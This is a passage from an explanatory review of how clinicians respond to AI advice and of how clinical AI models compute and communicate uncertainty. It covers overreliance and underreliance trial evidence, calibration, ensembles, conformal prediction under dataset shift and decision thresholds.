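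In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was 0, but the physicians' average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2. They had treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others.

Following the labels may have made them look accurate, which could explain the first result. If physicians give a drug that works to 89% of one group and 56% of the other, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second will recover. A physician who looked only at which patients recovered would have seen what the labels predicted. To discover the mistake, she had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often and the physicians still believed the labels.

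The physicians' behaviour may have been partly reasonable, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system could be sensible in that position, as when doctors follow an established protocol. This is a better excuse for the decisions to treat than for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

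Learning from experience is probably harder in a real clinic. The physicians in these experiments learned every outcome immediately, but in practice a cancer the software misses may be diagnosed years later at another hospital. A false alarm often leads to a further test that reveals the mistake within weeks. Doctors may therefore hear about a model's false alarms much more often than its misses, and come to distrust its warnings while trusting its negative results too much.

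Experience with a model also mainly teaches a doctor how often it is right overall. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they could reasonably conclude that the system was reliable. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, and even a radiologist who worked out that error rate would not have known which suggestions were wrong.

Using a model for a long time may even weaken the skill doctors need to notice its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began to use it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared the two periods, so other changes between them could explain some of the fall.

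### Ignoring right advice

In the CLOT trial, doctors rejected most of the advice they received (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023, *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*). The trial randomly assigned 17,427 stays at a children's hospital in Nashville to usual care or to care guided by a model. Every day, the model estimated each child's risk of developing a blood clot. If the risk reached 2.5% in the model-guided group, a haematologist reviewed the child's records on weekdays and, where it seemed appropriate, recommended a drug that prevents clots. The haematologist did not tell the child's doctors the predicted probability.

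The doctors followed 74 of the 287 recommendations (25.8%). Clots occurred in 0.9% of stays in the model-guided group and 0.7% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had little chance of showing a benefit, because only 74 of the 974 stays that reached the risk threshold in the model-guided group led to treatment on the model's advice.

However, nobody knows whether the doctors were wrong to refuse. Clots developed in 9.5% of the children whose doctors followed the recommendation and in 4.2% of those whose doctors did not. After Walker and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk, neither group differed clearly from high-risk children in usual care. The doctors may have chosen to treat the sickest children, so these figures don't show that the drug was useless, but they also don't suggest that refusing it was a mistake. The recommendation also came from a haematologist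 rather than an on-screen message.

Underreliance is easier to identify when the right answer is known. Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, asked ten cardiologists to judge whether each of 44 patients had had this irregular heart rhythm for more than a year, which makes a common treatment less likely to work. The cardiologists answered first alone, then with the model's prediction and a chart of how much each predictor had contributed to it. They apparently weren't shown a probability.

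The model was right about 81.8% of the patients. The cardiologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.6% when they saw its predictions, but they would have done ten points better by accepting every one. Their final answer differed from the model's in 17.3% of cases. (The discussion section of the article gives 24.3%.)

Because the question had only two possible answers, these averages are enough to work out how often the cardiologists made each kind of mistake. When they rejected a prediction, they were right only if the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy was 10.2 points below the model's, so they must have rejected correct predictions 10.2 points more often than wrong ones. Rejections made up 17.3% of answers, so about 13.8% of answers were rejections of correct predictions and about 3.6% were rejections of wrong ones. About four in five rejections were therefore mistakes, or about seven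 in ten if the true rejection rate was 24.3%.

The table shows the result per 100 answers, next to an imaginary doctor who recognises every wrong prediction but also rejects many correct ones.

| Advice and response | Type of reliance | Cardiologists | Imaginary doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | Appropriate | 68.0 | 53.4 |
| Right advice, rejected | Underreliance | 13.8 | 28.4 |
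| Wrong advice, followed | Overreliance | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | Appropriate | 3.6 | 18.2 |
| **Correct answers** | | **71.6** | **71.6** |

Both have the same accuracy, but they need different kinds of help. The imaginary doctor would benefit from more trust in the model. The cardiologists would also gain from more trust on average, but they would then accept even more of its mistakes. They need help in telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. ("Followed" in the table only means that the final answer matched the model's, so the 14.6 includes mistakes that the cardiologists would have made without it.)

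Most studies report only average performance. Of the 33 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that measured clinicians' performance with AI, 26 used accuracy. Only two of all 45 studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Averages can also hide differences between groups of doctors. In the aneurysm study, readers as a whole correctly cleared 79% of patients without an aneurysm, both with and without AI. With AI, the figure fell from 81% to 66% among residents and rose in the two more experienced groups. None of these changes was statistically significant.

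### Why do clinicians reject good advice?

Some clinicians are too confident in their own judgement. Shimoo and colleagues tested this by showing a second group of ten cardiologists how poorly the first ten had done. Seeing those results made no clear difference, and the second group's answers differed from the model's in 20.9% of cases. Each cardiologist could still have believed they were better than the first ten.

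The cardiologists also relied on a sign that was less useful here than they thought. Eighteen of the 20 considered the size of the heart's left atrium important, since the atrium tends to grow when the condition lasts. The model gave atrial size little weight and relied most on heart rate. All the patients were due to have the treatment, which doctors tend not to offer to people with a very large atrium, so atrial size no longer separated long-standing cases from recent ones in this group.

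Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which more self-confident clinicians followed wrong advice less often, and two in which less self-confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Confident clinicians are probably harder to persuade whether the model is right or wrong.

A doctor may also have information that the model lacks. Doctors in the CLOT trial explained some refusals by saying that the child was about to go home or would probably have a central line removed within a day. A central line, which is a tube in a large vein, makes clots more likely. The model's inputs included whether a child had received one, but apparently not whether there were plans to remove it. In such cases, the doctor had good reason to think the estimate was too high.

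Past false alarms may be a third cause, though the evidence is indirect. Among the children in usual care whose risk reached 2.5%, about 5.4% developed a clot, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. The model was very informative, but for every child who reached 2.5% and developed a clot, about 18 others reached it and did not. A doctor who judged the recommendations by her own patients' outcomes might easily conclude that they were nearly always wrong. Whether treatment would have been worthwhile depends on the *decision threshold*, which reflects how the harm of a clot compares with the harm of giving the drug.

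General distrust of computers probably plays some part. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI agreed with it less often, and that these attitudes made them accept advice more readily if they thought it came from a person. But the doctors in the CLOT trial heard the advice from a person and still refused about three-quarters of it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, attitudes towards AI did not predict how closely physicians followed the labels.

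### How realistic are staged mistakes?

Researchers who study wrong advice usually need more of it than a good medical system would produce. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Half of the scans in the aneurysm study had a false finding, and the labels Vinas and colleagues used contained no information.

Following wrong advice lowers clinicians' average accuracy much less when wrong advice is rare. Suppose that inexperienced radiologists are right 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, they will be right about 62% of the time overall. If only 3% are wrong, that rises to about 78%.

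But doctors who see frequent mistakes may become suspicious, so these experiments may underestimate how readily they would follow a rare one. A simulated mistake can also be easier or harder to spot than a real one. Kim and colleagues add that their readers probably examined the scans more carefully than usual, because they knew they were looking for aneurysms and did not have a normal day's work to finish.

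Results from practice are more favourable to AI. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial shows that AI support can do more good than harm overall, but not how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from overreliance too limited to establish how large or lasting that harm is.

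### Remedies that do not show uncertainty

In the RSNA's press release, Dratsch suggests guarding against wrong advice by teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. However, Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Explanations can even make clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice, as they did in three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

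Another approach is to ask doctors to judge the AI's reliability for themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. For each of 20 patients, the physicians had three minutes to read the medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses from a widely used AI system, and then to suggest up to three diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis for ten of the patients, which was close to the system's usual performance (45.1% of 381 patients). Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

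This question did not make them more accurate. They found the correct diagnosis for 41.5% of patients, compared with 46% in the group that was not asked. With so few physicians, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the 15-point gain the researchers had hoped to detect is unlikely.

The physicians were also poor at judging the lists. They believed 87 of 100 lists that contained the correct diagnosis, but also 64 of 100 that did not. Those who judged a list correctly were much more likely to find the diagnosis (54.5% against 20.8%), and Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better judgement of the AI would improve diagnosis. It is at least as plausible that finding the diagnosis helped physicians judge the list. A physician who already knows that a patient has appendicitis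 only needs to check whether appendicitis is on the list. If she doesn't know the diagnosis, being asked to think about the list gives her no new information.

A hospital could instead hide the advice most likely to mislead doctors, an approach called AI suppression. Unlike a warning, it does not depend on the doctor's attention. In the pathology study, when the software's confidence was low, the pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis about equally well with and without AI (average kappa was 0.53 with AI and 0.52 without, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Hiding the low-confidence predictions would therefore have lowered average agreement only slightly. It would also have removed the misleading advice behind all 19 shared mistakes, though the pathologists' readings without AI suggest that they would have corrected only about five of them.

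Hiding low-confidence predictions can't prevent a doctor from rejecting good advice, and it leaves the software's confident mistakes in place. In the same study, the software wrongly classified three pre-cancerous slides as cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three, but a hospital using this approach would have to rely on its doctors to catch every confident mistake.

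## How is the uncertainty computed, and when is the figure itself wrong?

A confidence score helps a doctor only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. The pathology software was sometimes wrong with high confidence. How much a doctor can rely on a score depends on how the developers computed it and which patients they tested it on.

### The network's own probability

A neural network might sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, naevus (an ordinary mole) and keratosis (a rough or warty growth). Its last layer produces one number for each diagnosis, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. If the numbers are *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the share for the first diagnosis is exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)). For instance, the numbers 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become 70% melanoma, 20% naevus and 10% keratosis.

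This formula does not ensure that 70 out of 100 patients with a 70% score have melanoma. Hullman, Wu and colleagues call softmax values "pseudo-probabilities" for this reason (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Hirsch and Goldberger say the values tend to be over-optimistic (*A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set*, 2024).

Developers can correct them by *recalibration*, which uses patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all the network's numbers by a constant *T* before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the percentages above become 52, 28 and 20. With *T* = 0.5, they become 91, 7 and 2. Developers choose the *T* that best fits the known diagnoses. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the diagnoses, so the network is right about as many patients as before. Platt scaling fits a logistic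 regression to the model's scores, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score increases.

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions of similar size, find the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, used this measure on five models for chronic kidney disease. Recalibrating with isotonic regression reduced one model's error from 34.5 percentage points to 2.2, but Platt scaling raised another's from 3.1 to 30.7. Eniolade had only 60 patients for recalibration and 61 for testing, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that recalibration can make a model's calibration worse.

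After successful recalibration, a doctor can read "70% melanoma" as a predicted probability, provided the patient resembles those used for recalibration. However, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* concludes that softmax captures only aleatoric uncertainty and is overconfident when epistemic uncertainty is high. For example, if the photograph shows a kind of lesion absent from the network's training data, softmax still divides 100% among the same three diagnoses.

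### The spread across several networks

Developers can estimate predictive uncertainty by training an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps five or ten networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The average of their answers is the predicted probability, and the standard deviation is the predictive uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate one patient's probability of melanoma at 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, and another patient's at 40%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%. Both averages are 70%, but the second depends heavily on the random starting settings, so a doctor has good reason to distrust it.

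Close agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that the 70% is right, because networks that learned from the same photographs can have the same gaps, just as a doctor and a model can make the same mistakes. The biosignal review gives agreement more weight, comparing an ensemble to a group of people and suggesting that a case on which all the networks agree must be very certain.

Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. In ordinary dropout, developers switch off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, often so that it doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. In the Monte Carlo version, they also do this at prediction time, running the same photograph through the network 50 or 100 times with different units switched off, so the answers vary. A doctor can read the average and the spread as she would for an ensemble, though the size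 of the spread also depends on how many units the developers choose to switch off.

Dropout needs no extra training, but it multiplies the computing needed for every prediction. That hardly matters for one scan, but it could rule out the method for a monitor that classifies heartbeats continuously. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computing to train, but less than dropout for each prediction afterwards.

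Ensembles also seem to cope better with unfamiliar data. The biosignal review cites work by Xia and colleagues on heart rhythms and breathing sounds, in which ensembles represented uncertainty under dataset shift better than dropout. The advantage may not be universal. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple uncertainty measure from one network did better than an ensemble when researchers tested a model that processes both images and text on X-rays from a different collection.

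Both methods roughly approximate Bayesian prediction, which considers every possible setting of the network's internal weights. It gives each setting a plausibility based on the training data and averages the predictions accordingly:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *W*) *p*(*W* | *D*) d*W*

Here *x* is the patient's data, *y* the diagnosis, *D* the training data and *W* the weights. Suppose only three settings of the weights were possible, with plausibilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they gave a patient risks of 20%, 30% and 60%. The Bayesian prediction would be 31%, and the differences between the three risks would show how uncertain it was. A real network has far too many possible settings for an exact calculation. Variational inference, a common shortcut, replaces the true range of plausible settings with a simpler one, and Kompa and colleagues warn that it tends to underestimate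 that range. They also describe an early benchmark of dataset shift by Ovadia and colleagues, in which variational methods gave good uncertainty estimates only on simple datasets.

Some developers also use the spread to split a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The biosignal review concludes that current methods cannot do this reliably in classification, because the two estimates rise and fall together.

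### A list built to contain the right answer

Conformal prediction turns a model's percentages into a *prediction set*, a list of diagnoses built to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases. It works with almost any model, even a badly calibrated one. The usual version needs a separate group of patients with known diagnoses for calibration.

Suppose the developers have 99 such patients and accept an error rate of 10%. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with melanoma scores 0.05 if the model gave melanoma a 95% probability, and 0.90 if it gave melanoma 10%. The developers sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If this score is 0.82, a new patient's list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 18%, because 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The patient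 for whom the model gave probabilities of 70% for melanoma, 20% for naevus and 10% for keratosis therefore gets the list {melanoma, naevus}.

The method assumes that the new patient and the calibration patients are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. If so, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This coverage holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the lists become long. With only eight calibration patients, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so every list would have to include every diagnosis.

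A long list usually means that the model could not narrow down the diagnosis, but a short list can mean the same. If a model gave six diagnoses about 17% each, none would reach the 18% cutoff and the list would be empty. Other scoring rules avoid this problem by adding diagnoses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold.

### Why 90% coverage is no promise about this patient

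The 90% is an average over all patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and 94% of their lists contain the true diagnosis. The other 100 have rare conditions, and only 54% of their lists contain it. The true diagnosis is then on the list for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, so overall coverage is 90%.

Even specialists describe coverage as if it applied to one patient. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient who receives the list {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, and conclude that he has B or D "with 95% probability". The confidence level doesn't imply that probability for an individual patient. Hullman and colleagues find the same mistake in applied papers that call conformal prediction "personalized".

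Both Hullman and colleagues and Kompa and colleagues report that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data. This is roughly because the calibration data may include no one with a given patient's exact combination of features. Unless the developers assume that similar patients have similar diagnoses, they can't use other patients' scores to estimate how often the model is wrong for someone exactly like her. A method could then guarantee the coverage only by giving lists of diagnoses too long to be useful.

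The 90% is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients. With any one group of 99, the true coverage could easily be 87% or 93%. The standard deviation of coverage across groups is about three percentage points with 99 patients and about one point with 999.

Developers can promise something in between with Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets separate thresholds for different groups, such as men and women or patients with and without a particular blood test. Coverage then holds on average within each group, but each group needs enough calibration patients.

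Coverage can differ widely between groups in practice. In one test in *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, average coverage on chest images for pneumonia was the intended 90.0%, but it was 84.2% for one of the two classes and 92.0% for the other. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports a wider gap for seven kinds of skin lesion. The lists contained five of the seven diagnoses on average and included the correct one in 96.0% of cases overall, but in only 60.0% of cases for the worst-covered diagnosis. On images from a different collection, the lowest coverage for any diagnosis was 21.1%. Using a separate threshold for each diagnosis raised coverage on those images above 92% for every diagnosis, but lengthened the average list on the original images to six.

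Coverage, the share of patients whose list includes the true outcome, can be close to its target overall but far below it among patients who die. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used records from 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 American hospitals. Its models predicted from the first day's data whether a patient would die in hospital, and each was tested at hospitals that had not contributed to its training or calibration. For one model, built from many decision trees, overall coverage was 89.5% against a target of 90%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a list that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so lists containing only "survival" for nearly everyone could be right almost 90% of the time.

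You et al. then multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalculated the thresholds. The ranking of patients stayed the same, and so did overall coverage (to within 0.1 percentage points), but coverage among those who died rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four instead reduced coverage among those who died to 2.4%. A hospital that checked only overall coverage would have noticed no difference between the original and the two altered versions.

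Setting separate thresholds by outcome and level of risk raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients then received a list containing both death and survival. Such a list doesn't overstate certainty, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients to watch most closely.

### Does the uncertainty estimate pick out the doubtful cases?

An uncertainty estimate should also separate the patients for whom a model works well from those for whom it works badly. Researchers can test this by grouping patients by the model's confidence and comparing its performance across the groups. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk* (Agius, Brieghel and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that weakens the immune system. Many patients need no treatment at first, but some soon develop a serious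 infection. Its model combines 28 algorithms to predict whether a patient will have such an infection or need cancer treatment within two years.

Among 646 Danish patients whose data were not used to build the model, 261 received a high-confidence prediction and 385 a low-confidence one. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in patients labelled high-risk divided by the rate in those labelled low-risk, was 7.3 for high-confidence predictions and 2.1 for low-confidence ones. A doctor could therefore give a high-confidence label much more weight. Confidence was also sensibly lower when information was missing. Most predictions based only on the basic data from diagnosis had low confidence, and adding past infections and laboratory results raised it.

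Agius and colleagues describe this confidence as agreement among the 28 algorithms, but they calculated it from the average of the risks they predicted. A prediction had high confidence if the average was above 58% or below 28%. If 14 algorithms gave a patient a 95% risk and the other 14 gave 25%, the average would be 60%, so the prediction would count as high-confidence despite the disagreement. If all 28 gave 50%, the prediction would count as low-confidence even though the algorithms agreed perfectly.

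The difference between 7.3 and 2.1 is therefore less surprising than it looks, because patients with predicted risks of 80% and 10% should differ more in outcome than patients with risks of 55% and 35%, even if a single algorithm made the predictions. The result shows that the average risk was informative. To find out whether disagreement among the algorithms adds anything, researchers would have to compare patients with the same average risk but different spreads.

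The model separated patients less well in a German group, for which the researchers had only 11 of the 33 laboratory variables and no record of earlier infections. In the Danish patients with complete follow-up, 27.8% of the confident high-risk group and 83.5% of the confident low-risk group went two years without an infection or treatment. In Germany, the figures were 43.9% and 75.3%. The mix of patients may explain part of the difference, since half of those at high risk had entered a trial of early treatment and were not in the comparison. But the researchers also redefined high confidence for the German group as the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk and the 30% with the lowest. This rule would give half of the patients a high-confidence label no matter how little data the model had on them.

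### What happens at a new hospital?

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that future patients will resemble those in the developers' data, and dataset shift breaks this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the coverage guarantee fails if either the images or the mix of diagnoses changes. In practice, the shortfall in coverage varies widely.

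In several recent studies, the loss of coverage was moderate. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that lists with a 90% target covered 90.4% of cases in the original collection and 84.2% in images from a different kind of device. The average list grew from 1.56 diagnoses to 1.89, which was too little to restore the coverage but would have given doctors some warning that the model was less sure. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods for pancreatic cancer on patients from another study. With a 95% target, the best method covered 85.3% of cases and the worst 78.0%, and a correction for covariate shift did not close the gap. Nearly every list contained a single answer, so its length would not have warned doctors of a problem.

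Accuracy doesn't predict which models will keep their coverage. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) compared models that predict death from sepsis using patients' gene activity, testing them on four groups of patients in turn. A model that summarised the genes by biological pathway averaged 91.0% coverage against a target of 90%. Models that used individual genes fell well short of the target, even though they distinguished survivors from non-survivors comparably well.

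Eniolade took the five kidney-disease models, trained on patients from a hospital in India, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, the most dramatic failure here, though it comes from the weakest test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every Boston patient, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The disease was also much rarer in Boston (23.7% of patients, against 62.5%). No hospital should use a model this way, and Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test. The logistic regression gave every Boston patient a list with exactly one diagnosis, which is as certain as a list can look. These lists were right for 23.7% of patients, the same as the share with kidney disease, so the model had apparently diagnosed everyone with the disease.

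Confident mistakes also appeared in a more realistic test on chest X-rays. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using about 191,000 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The networks' AUC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital.

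The researchers had also recalibrated the networks by temperature scaling on 202 CheXpert images, which raised the networks' confidence (*T* was between 0.75 and 0.82). At the new hospital, this did not clearly improve the expected calibration error, and the average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 72.1% to 76.4%. This rise was mathematically certain, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as an important safety finding. For a yes-or-no question, a *T* below 1 moves every probability away from 50% without moving any across it, so the network makes the same mistakes with more confidence. The more useful result is that raising confidence to fit images from one hospital brought no clear benefit at another.

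Even a well-calibrated network is wrong in about one in ten of the cases where it is 90% confident, so high confidence in a wrong answer isn't always a fault. Calibration shows whether there are too many such mistakes. Both networks were clearly miscalibrated for fluid around the lungs at the new hospital, where the expected calibration error was 10 points for DenseNet and 18 for ResNet even before recalibration.

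Some confident mistakes probably came from a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced DenseNet when it reported a collapsed lung with at least 90% confidence. The heatmap centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct reports, and it looked the same in all eight false alarms. The network may have learned where collapsed lungs tend to appear in CheXpert images rather than what they look like. With so few images, the evidence is suggestive at best. But if the network did learn this shortcut, an ensemble of networks trained on CheXpert could learn it too and agree on the same false alarms with high confidence.

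Uncertainty estimates can still flag most of a model's errors when new data differ from the training data. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a model misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from an outside source, and conformal prediction flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain. The difference between the outside samples and the training data was statistically detectable but may have been small. The flags would also be less helpful to a doctor if many of the 660 correctly classified samples were flagged too.

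### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital can restore average coverage by resetting the threshold with data from its own patients. In the sepsis study, coverage came close to the target for all the models once the researchers calibrated them on patients from the group being tested. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar result for images of blood cells. The researchers took 2,000 images from an outside collection, used half to set new thresholds and tested the lists on the other half. Coverage was 90.2% with a target of 90%, and 94.6% with a target of 95%. The theory predicts this, since both halves came from the same collection. A hospital's future patients may differ from its past ones, so it would need to reset the threshold again after a change such as buying a new scanner.

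If only the mix of diagnoses has changed, the hospital may not need new calibration patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* suggests reweighting the old ones to match the mix in the hospital's records. If melanoma made up 10% of the calibration patients but only 5% of the hospital's, each melanoma patient would count about half as much. This works only if each disease looks the same in both groups of patients.

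Average coverage across several hospitals can look right even when coverage at each one is too high or too low. If lists cover 84% of patients at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the average is 90%. You et al. found this kind of cancellation in their results. Their calibration method appeared to bring coverage closer to the target when they pooled all the hospitals, but when they examined each hospital separately, the advantage shrank for all three models and disappeared for one.

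New thresholds also can't make a poor model informative. If a model can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones, as in the kidney study, correct thresholds would list both answers for most patients. Rare diseases remain difficult too, because a hospital would need about 99,000 patients to find 99 calibration cases of a diagnosis that occurs in one patient in 1,000. For a model that predicts five-year survival, the hospital would have to wait five years to learn the outcomes, and its patients and treatments may have changed again by then.

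## What should a clinician do with a probability, an interval or a list of diagnoses?

Suppose a well-calibrated model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. Whether the doctor should treat him depends on how much treatment would help him if he has the disease, how much it would harm him if he doesn't, and whether she can find out more before deciding.

### The decision threshold

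Suppose treating a sick patient gains 4 units of health and treating a healthy patient loses 1, compared with leaving the same patient untreated. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain from treatment is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1. This is zero when *p* is 20%, the *decision threshold*, and the doctor should treat a patient whose risk is higher. At 30%, for example, the expected gain is 0.5, so the doctor should treat the patient even though he probably doesn't have the disease. In general, if treating a sick patient brings a benefit *B* and treating a healthy one does harm *H*, the threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*).

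The threshold depends on what the patient cares about as well as on medical facts. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) take thresholds from 5% to 25% as reasonable for a biopsy to look for aggressive prostate cancer. A man with a 5% threshold would accept 19 needless biopsies to find one such cancer, while a man with a 25% threshold would accept three. If both have a 15% risk, only the man with the 5% threshold should have the biopsy. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the threshold axis "preference" on graphs that compare models across thresholds.

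### When does uncertainty about the risk matter?

A predicted risk of 30% can be the average of very different possibilities. One patient's risk might be equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and another's equally likely to be 25% or 35%. If the doctor has to decide now, she should treat both patients, with an expected gain of 0.5 each. The table shows the expected gain if she can find out more first without any downside.

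| | Risk is 10% or 50% | Risk is 25% or 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First find out which risk is right | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| First find out whether the patient has the disease | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If the risk might be 10% or 50%, knowing which is right can change the decision. At 10% the doctor would not treat, for a gain of 0, and at 50% she would, for an expected gain of 1.5. If the two risks are equally likely, the average gain is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she treats without knowing, so the information is worth 0.25. She should accept a delay, a referral or an unpleasant test to get it only if the burden on the patient is less than 0.25 on the same scale. If the risk is 25% or 35%, she would treat in either case, so the information is worth nothing.

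Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's range of possible risks lies on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60% lies below and 40% above, the doctor might seek more information. But this split doesn't show how much that information would help. With a threshold of 20%, a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 19% or 22% has the same even split as one whose risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, yet finding out the true risk would be only a tenth as valuable for the first patient. Both of that patient's possible risks are close to the threshold, where treating and not treating have almost the same expected result.

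As the last row of the table shows, a perfect biopsy would be worth 0.70 for both patients, because its value depends only on the average risk. An imperfect test would also be worth the same for both, provided that its error rates are known and do not depend on which risk estimate is right. Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about the heart patient with the wider spread of estimates. The spread is a reason to look for something that would show which estimate is right, such as a model trained on more patients like him or a specialist who has seen many of them, but it is not by itself a reason to order an ordinary diagnostic test.

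Further information can also be valuable when the interval is narrow. Suppose half the patients with a 30% risk carry a gene variant that the model ignores, and that carriers have a 50% risk and the others 10%. With data on a million patients, the interval around 30% would be tiny, but a free gene test would still be worth 0.25. For a carrier, 30% and 50% are both correct, because they describe different groups he belongs to. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist, because anyone belongs to an infinite number of groups.

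### Should clinicians see an interval around the risk?

Vickers and colleagues give the clearest argument for deciding on the best estimate alone. They imagine a statistician choosing between two buses to catch a train. One bus gets to the station in time on 70% of journeys and the other on 67%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the statistician has to take one of them and should take the first. The uncertainty is only a reason to collect more journey times for the next trip.

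The paper is about whether to use a model at all, rather than the risk of one patient. In its main example, a hypothetical test on 600 men, a prostate model saves about 9 biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%, after allowing for the cancers it misses. The benefit falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). At a threshold of 7.5%, researchers would need about 12,000 men to have a reasonable chance of reaching significance, and men would go on having unnecessary biopsies while the researchers waited. By the same reasoning, a doctor who must choose today between treating and not treating a patient should go by the average risk, however wide the interval.

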